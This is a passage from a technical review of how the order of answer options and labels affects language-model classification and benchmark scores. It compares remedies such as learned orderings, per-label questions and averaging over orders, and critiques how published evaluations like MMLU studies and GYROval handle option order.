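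A third version gave every option the same starting position number and prevented the model from using one option when processing another. After training, only 0.5% of answers changed when the options were reordered, and accuracy was 86.0%. When Zhang and colleagues blocked comparisons between options in an ordinary Qwen model, its accuracy collapsed, probably because, unlike Laya, it hadn't been trained to work that way.

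### Learning an order for each question

Jiao, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Embracing Positional Bias in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Permutation Equivariant Neural Networks*, start from the fact that a model often answers correctly under some orders and not others. Their system, EMBER, is a small network with 2.36 million parameters that tries to find a good order for each question:

1. The network reads the question and the options, without any information about where each option stood in the list.
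2. It computes a score for every possible order of the options.
3. The program lists the options in the highest-scoring order and asks the language model once.
4. The program matches the chosen letter back to its option.

The network should choose the same final order whatever order the user starts with, so the language model gets the same prompt. Sorting the labels alphabetically gives the same kind of guarantee, but the network learns which order to use from labeled questions. Training rewards orders under which the language model answers correctly. It also keeps the scores apart, because if two orders tied, the result would depend on the starting order.

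That second part was essential. Without it, Llama-2-7B with EMBER scored 39.1% on MMLU, but 12.9% when a question counted as right only if the model answered it correctly under every starting order. With it, both scores were about 39.4%.

Jiao and colleagues tested EMBER on six older open models. It raised accuracy on MMLU from 52.2% to 57.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 54.3% to 56.9% for Qwen-2.5-7B, and from 24.8% to 33.2% for Falcon-7B. It beat prior correction in every test, but the comparison did not include averaging over orders.

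Jiao and colleagues found that EMBER tended to move right answers to the letters at which Llama-2-7B was most accurate, so its network must be able to recognize right answers to some extent. With a fixed list of classes, the network could become a small text classifier that passes its prediction to the language model through the order of the list. If there are enough labeled texts to train it, an ordinary classifier trained on the same texts is also worth trying.

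EMBER doesn't suit long lists of labels because it scores every order. It needs 120 scores per text for five labels and more than 3.6 million for ten.

### Asking about each label separately

The last approach puts each label in its own prompt, so label order can't affect the scores. In *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers*, Kumar (2026) asks the model whether the text expresses the label, then scores the label as the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no".

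In Kumar's task, a text can have several labels, so the program accepts each label whose score passes a threshold. It uses 200 labeled examples to set the thresholds, the scaling of the scores and the wording of the question. If each text had exactly one label, the program could choose the label with the highest score. A few labeled texts would still be useful for correcting the scores, because a model may be more likely to output "yes" for some labels than for others.

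The models were diffusion language models, which fill in masked positions in a text instead of writing from left to right. On a collection of Reuters news stories, asking about each label separately, instead of putting all the labels and their blank answers into one prompt, raised macro-F1 from 10.9 to 38.2 out of 100. But the single prompt was an unusually weak baseline, since the model output "yes" for the alphabetically first label on every story. The gain is therefore weak evidence of how separate questions would compare with an ordinary lettered list.

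Asking a separate question about each label takes as many calls as using every rotation, 5,000 for 1,000 texts and five labels, but each question can be short. If a left-to-right model reuses its results for the text, a 100-token shared part and five 10-token questions total 150 tokens per text, compared with 200 for five rotations and 120 for a single list.

The disadvantage of asking about each label separately is that the model never compares them. A review might get a "yes" for both "positive" and "very positive", and the difference between the two scores may not mean much. When classes overlap, listing the labels together lets the model weigh one against another.

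With very many labels, a model that needs less compute can first draw up a shortlist, but the final model then can't choose a label left off it. Splitting a list into groups can also remove the correct label at an earlier step. For European Union laws with 100 possible subjects, Kumar shortlisted the 32 whose descriptions were most similar to each document. These shortlists contained only 31% of the correct subjects, so F1 could not exceed about 47%.

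Other kinds of model also avoid listing the options. *BTZSC* (2026), a benchmark for zero-shot text classification, tests LLMs on lettered options alongside cross-encoders and embedding models. A cross-encoder usually reads a text together with one candidate label and returns a score. An embedding model turns each text and each label into a list of numbers and chooses the label closest to the text. It processes each label once for the whole collection, so 1,000 texts and five labels take 1,005 short computations.

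## Option order in published evaluations

Evaluators handle option order in at least five ways, and the resulting scores don't all measure the same thing. Suppose a model classifies 100 texts using two labels, which the prompt can list in either order. The model is right in both orders on 60 texts, only in the first order on 20, only in the second on 10, and in neither on 10.

| What the evaluator does | Score | What the score estimates |
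|---|---|---|
| Uses the first order throughout | 80% | Accuracy in that order |
| Picks an order at random for each text | About 75%, give or take 3 points | Mean accuracy over orders |
| Runs both orders and averages the two scores | 75% | Mean accuracy over orders |
| Averages the probabilities for each text and scores the result | Anywhere from 60% to 90% | Accuracy of the averaged prediction |
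| Counts a text only if the model is right in both orders | 60% | Share of texts the model gets right whichever order it sees |

Shuffling the labels once and then using that list for every text still gives the accuracy in a single order.

### Software defaults

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, keeps the options in the order of the data file unless the user asks for a shuffle. Its reference page *inspect_ai.dataset* lists the setting `shuffle_choices` as off by default in all three data-loading functions. A separate setting, `shuffle`, reorders the questions but not the options within them.

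According to UK AISI's *Solvers*, the component that prints the lettered options has no shuffle setting, and the MMLU example there keeps the options in the order they have in the data file. UK AISI's *Datasets* explains how to shuffle the options while loading the data, with an optional seed that makes the order reproducible. The program updates the letter of the right answer to match. Because the shuffle happens at loading, asking each question several times in one run presumably repeats the same order, so an evaluator who wants several orders would have to load the data with several seeds.

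The LM Evaluation Harness is an open-source tool that ran the tests behind Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. An example in its *Concepts & Architecture* guide prints the letters A to D beside the options in the order the dataset stores them. According to its *Task Configuration Reference*, users can supply the options as a template, a dataset column, a list or a function. A function could return the options in a new order, provided that the answer key changes to match.

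Keeping the answer options in the dataset's original order matters less for an exam like MMLU than for a classification dataset, where the same label comes first for every text.

### A stricter score for MMLU

In *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024) tested ten leading open models on the original questions and on two versions with the answer options randomly shuffled. They counted a question as correct only if the model answered both the original and the shuffled version correctly, and averaged the result over the two shuffles.

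| Model | Original accuracy | Right in both versions | Points lost | Points a "know or guess" model would lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, instruction-tuned | 80.3% | 75.3% | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Llama-3-70B | 78.9% | 72.4% | 6.5 | 5.3 |
| Yi-34B | 75.8% | 67.7% | 8.1 | 6.1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, instruction-tuned | 70.6% | 60.7% | 9.9 | 7.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 70.4% | 60.9% | 9.5 | 7.4 |
| Llama-2-70B | 69.0% | 58.8% | 10.2 | 7.8 |
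| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 66.4% | 58.0% | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 59.3% | 46.5% | 12.8 | 10.2 |
| Falcon-40B, instruction-tuned | 54.7% | 39.8% | 14.9 | 11.3 |
| Gemma-7B, instruction-tuned | 51.7% | 38.0% | 13.7 | 12.1 |

Gupta and colleagues describe this as a fall in accuracy for every model, but no model could have improved on this measure, because it can't exceed the original accuracy. Ordinary accuracy on the shuffled questions could have stayed the same if new right answers had replaced the lost ones.

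The last column, which is not from their study, shows the loss to expect from lucky guesses. A model that always answers some questions correctly and picks A on the rest would have a loss equal to a quarter of its error rate, because a correct guess of A stays correct after a shuffle only one time in four. Two of the real models lost almost exactly that much. The others lost one to four points more, probably because on some questions they favored the right answer but did not choose it in every order.

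Only the two Mixtral models, which had been 0.2 points apart, swapped places in the ranking. On problem-solving subjects such as high school mathematics, Llama-2-70B also fell half a point behind the much smaller Llama-3-8B.

Gupta and colleagues also found that more than 95% of MMLU's questions list their options in a logical order, such as 0, 1, 2, 3. Shuffling breaks that order and may make a question harder to read, so part of the accuracy loss may not come from the position of the right answer. Shuffling the labels of a sentiment scale could have the same effect.

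### A new random order on every run

When questions have no right answers, accuracy can't be used to detect an order effect. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, had eight models recommend what a state should do in 151 scenarios. Varying the state and adding sentences produced 9,514 prompts, and each model answered each prompt five times. A program put the options in a new random order every time and matched the chosen letter back to its option. The reported shares therefore estimate averages over option orders. For example, nuclear threats or nuclear use made up 8% to 23% of answers about escalation, depending on the model.

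Jensen and colleagues then checked whether the chosen options were spread evenly over the positions.

| Decision | Options | Even share | Largest departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far to escalate | 5 | 20% | 16.5% to 22.7% |
| Whether to cooperate on arms control | 2 | 50% | 65.3% for the second option (Llama 4 Maverick) |
| How strongly to oppose another state's program | 3 | 33.3% | 38.7% |
| Whether to pursue nuclear weapons | 2 | 50% | 50.2% |

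They conclude that position is not a major concern. That is reasonable for escalation but understates the problem for Llama on arms control. When the order is random, an answer that depends only on content appears in each position half the time. For Llama to choose the second option 65.3% of the time, swapping the two options must change at least 30.5% of its answers. Answers that follow position also pull the reported shares towards an even split. If 90% of the other answers favored cooperation, the measured share favoring it would be only about 78%.

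The even spread in the last row is weak evidence about order sensitivity, because the models nearly always recommended against pursuing nuclear weapons and the random ordering placed that option first about half the time.

The five runs gave the same answer on only 43% of the escalation prompts, which Jensen and colleagues present as inconsistency between identical runs. But each run used a new option order and a temperature of 1, so the figure mixes order sensitivity with sampling noise. Separating the two would have required repeated runs with the same order.

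### Many flips, nearly the same scale

Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, repeated seven political science studies with JEV, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option and writes no text. In one study, JEV chose the more knowledgeable of two people's explanations of how interest rates rise and fall. They paired each of 1,402 explanations with twenty others and asked JEV about every pair in both orders. A statistical model then turned the wins and losses into one score per explanation.

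Swapping the two explanations changed the winner in 8.8% of pairs. In a second study, about how uncertain people sounded when discussing the US debt ceiling, the figure was 8.5%. Random variation between runs explains little of this, because repeating 493 requests unchanged produced the same winner 98.6% of the time. The scores from the two orders still correlated at 0.982.

One reason is that nearly all the flips happened when the choice was close. The table covers the 27,367 interest-rate pairs without a tie. Because JEV could also answer that two explanations were equal, the explanation it favored could have a probability below 0.50.

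| JEV's probability for its choice | Pairs | Pairs that flipped | Share of all flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.50 | 5,537 | 36.6% | 84% |
| 0.50–0.70 | 2,984 | 11.5% | 14% |
| 0.70–0.85 | 2,881 | 1.4% | 2% |
| 0.85–0.95 | 3,862 | 0.03% | under 0.1% |
| Above 0.95 | 12,103 | 0% | 0% |

Two explanations that are hard to tell apart end up with similar scores, whichever of them wins.

Each score also pools many comparisons. If an explanation appears in twenty pairs and 8.8% of them flip, fewer than two of its results change. JEV leaned slightly towards the second explanation in this study, but an explanation that comes second in some pairs and first in others both gains and loses from that. If the flips went either way at random and the explanations' win rates were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the win rates from the two orders would correlate at about 0.97, close to the correlation for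 the real scores.

Option order affected a comparison between models. On the interest-rate pairs that people had also judged, GPT-6 Luna's calibration error was 0.145 with one order, about twice JEV's 0.071. When Denney and DiGiuseppe averaged over both orders, the two models did equally well.

### When flips change the result

Correlation does not detect a shift that affects every item equally. If reversing the option order made a model call 10% more reviews negative, products could keep almost the same ranking by score even though the overall share of negative reviews was wrong.

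Classification with a fixed list also lacks the protection that pairs provide, because each text usually gets one answer and the position the model favors holds the same label every time. Li tested how this affects later analysis, using the Llama models' labels for biomedical papers to estimate whether papers reporting a technical advance receive fewer citations than papers reporting a new finding. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter model. A coefficient of −0.322 means roughly 28% fewer citations.

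| Label list | Estimated effect on log citations | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.060 | 0.615 |
| Options reassigned to letters, version 1 | −0.322 | 0.010 |
| Options reassigned to letters, version 2 | −0.071 | 0.594 |
| Options moved with their letters, version 1 | −0.255 | 0.023 |
| Options moved with their letters, version 2 | +0.045 | 0.739 |

The papers and their citations are the same in every row, so only the model's labels differ. Depending on the option order, a researcher would report either a clear citation penalty or none. The 70-billion-parameter model's estimates varied less, ranging from −0.268 to −0.446 across the same five lists.

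This problem is worse for small classes. Experts had tagged only 109 of the 816 papers as technical advances, so moving a few dozen papers into or out of that group can change its average a lot.

### Answering from the options alone

Balancing positions can't remove clues in the options themselves. Ovcharov's hidden-question test on the Ukrainian judges' exam shows why. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently. Its options include the law's wording, "minor everyday transactions", as well as "various everyday transactions". A model that knows the law can recognize the right phrase without seeing the question.

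The table compares three models on the same 400 questions. Guessing would give 25%.

| Model | Question shown | Question hidden, printed order | Question hidden, mean over four positions of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 95.7% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.8% | 34.3% | 35.7% |
| Nova Pro | 57.8% | 25.5% | 27.1% |

Permuting the options hardly changed the hidden-question scores, because the telltale wording moves with the option.

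Balancing removes a high score that comes only from position. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% with the questions hidden, but it answered A 92% of the time, and A was right on 29% of the questions. To estimate the score from this habit alone, Ovcharov multiplied the share of the model's answers at each letter by the share of right answers at that letter, then added the products. The result was 28.7%, and subtracting it from 29.2% left half a point that might come from content. For GPT-5.6, the same subtraction left 26.5 points.

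Deleting the guessable questions did not solve the problem either. Ovcharov removed those that Claude Haiku 4.5 answered correctly without seeing the question in at least five of eight random option orders, leaving 8,128 of 11,990. With the question hidden, Haiku then scored 20.4% on the remaining questions, but GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 49.3%.

Ovcharov found no such leak in LEXam, another set of law questions, whose options are phrases like "i and iii" that refer to statements in the question. Class labels are more like those options, since the word "neutral" reveals nothing about a particular review. But a classifier can score well without using the text if it tends to output a common class. In a collection that is 70% neutral, a model that always answers "neutral" is 70% accurate under every order and after any averaging. An evaluator can check for this by running the prompt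 without the review in every label order and counting how often the model outputs each label.

### Prompt wording, missing options and wrong answer keys

An average over option orders still reflects only one wording of the prompt. Ovcharov also tried five wordings of the instruction with the questions shown, and accuracy varied by half a point for GPT-5.6, two points for Sonnet 4.6 and 3.7 points for Nova Pro. Effects were larger in other tests. *GYROval* cites a study in which model rankings matched poorly across prompt templates on 10 of 25 tasks. Averaging over orders also doesn't remove the effect of label words, which changed scores by more than a tenth in the stance-detection experiments. With three labels and 12 calls per text, an evaluator could cover all six orders under two wordings.

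The list may also lack the answer a model would otherwise give. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of their prompts, the models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers and in 28 of 72 answers on the other three subjects. Most of the alternatives they then proposed were close to a listed option, often with conditions attached. In classification, a list without "other" or "unclear" forces ambiguous texts into one of the named classes, and averaging over orders only makes that choice more repeatable.

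Errors in the reference labels also affect every order. EvalScope's *MMLU Redux* describes a corrected version of MMLU that fixes wrong keys, questions with no right option and questions with several. Ovcharov checked the exam's answer key with a second extraction program, which confirmed the key for 98.4% of the questions. If a model answers a wrongly keyed question correctly under every order, the evaluator marks it wrong every time. Some of the questions that a model still gets "wrong" after averaging may have wrong keys.

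Better questions would help with some of these problems. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur et al., 2025) recommends methods from educational testing, such as written standards for question writers and scoring rules that discourage guessing.

In one of the studies that Denney and DiGiuseppe repeated, two trained assistants judged whether tweets were about content moderation. They agreed on 93.9% of the tweets from 2021 and 85.6% of those from 2023, and the evaluation scored only the tweets on which they agreed. Leaving out tweets with doubtful labels, like filtering the texts in *Maya a1*, would probably make a model look more stable than it is on the whole collection.

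### Repeating one order or trying others

Evaluators with the budget for several calls per item disagree about how to use them. *GYROval* asked twenty models to choose between two reasonable courses of action, and scored each model by how often it chose the one that expressed a certain cultural value. It asked each question at least 30 times, with the options in a fixed order.

The design of *GYROval* means that a preference for one option position could affect its scores. An automatic check could identify the option that counts toward the score in 141 of the questions, and that option came second in 129 of them. If a model chose the second option five percentage points too often, its score would rise by about four points. *GYROval* reports that the ranking of models holds across topics, assigned roles, languages and temperatures. But all of those tests used the same option order, so a constant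 preference for the second option would help the ranking look stable. A pilot found no substantial order effect, though the researchers did not record its size or which models it used.

The reviewed evidence favors varying the order over repeating the same order. In one comparison at equal cost, GPT-4's agreement with the reference judgments was 60.9% with repeated samples alone and 62.5% when some calls used swapped positions. For ChatGPT, the figures were 55.6% and 58.7%. In another analysis, increasing the number of repeats from one to 20 raised a reliability measure only from 0.347 to 0.365. The opposing view, from the Stochastic CHAOS framework, is that a single deterministic answer hides rare behavior and that evaluators should sample many times.

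That argument is weak at temperature zero, which *GYROval* used for its main results. The typical model gave the same answer on 99.5% of repeats, and its roughly 6,750 answers carried about as much information as 227 independent ones. Asking 15 times in each order would have required no more queries and would have measured the order effect. The researchers plan a rerun with both orders.

They also argue that reordering is the only workable remedy for hosted models that return just text. Corrections based on letter preferences need probabilities, and in the experiments they cite, dropping the option letters lowered accuracy by 2.1 points on MMLU and 7.0 points on a common-sense test. This claim is slightly too strong, because a researcher can estimate the probabilities by sampling many answers, as Liusie and colleagues suggest. With two options, though, asking in both orders takes only two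 calls.

For questions without a right answer, *GYROval* recommends presenting the options in both orders and counting how often each position is chosen and how often the choice changes with the order.

### Advice for people who annotate text

Li borrows three checks from survey research for people who label texts with a language model: give the options different letters, move the options together with their letters, and ask a reversed question, such as which category does *not* describe the text. The first two test order sensitivity. The reversed question also changes the task, so a contradiction may come from the word "not" and should be counted separately. Across the three checks, the smallest model changed 10.5% to 25.4% of its labels.

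Li's fourth suggestion is a reliability score for each text. The model answers a yes-or-no question about each category separately, and the program rescales the "yes" probabilities so that they sum to 1. The score measures how far the result is from an even split:

R = Σ p_i · log(K · p_i), adding up over the K categories

With three categories, R is 0 for an even split, about 0.06 for probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, and about 0.70 for 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. Li calls an R of 0.7 or more high reliability and an R below 0.06 very low reliability. These cut-offs are based on how the probabilities look and apply only to three categories. A high R means that the model clearly prefers one label, but that label may be wrong.

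When a text's label flips, it is better to have a person read the text than to delete it. In some tests on the rarest category in Li's data, "Interesting Hypothesis", the labels that changed were up to 55 points more accurate than those that stayed the same. That category was also the least stable, so deleting every unstable text would disproportionately remove texts from the category that is already hardest to study.
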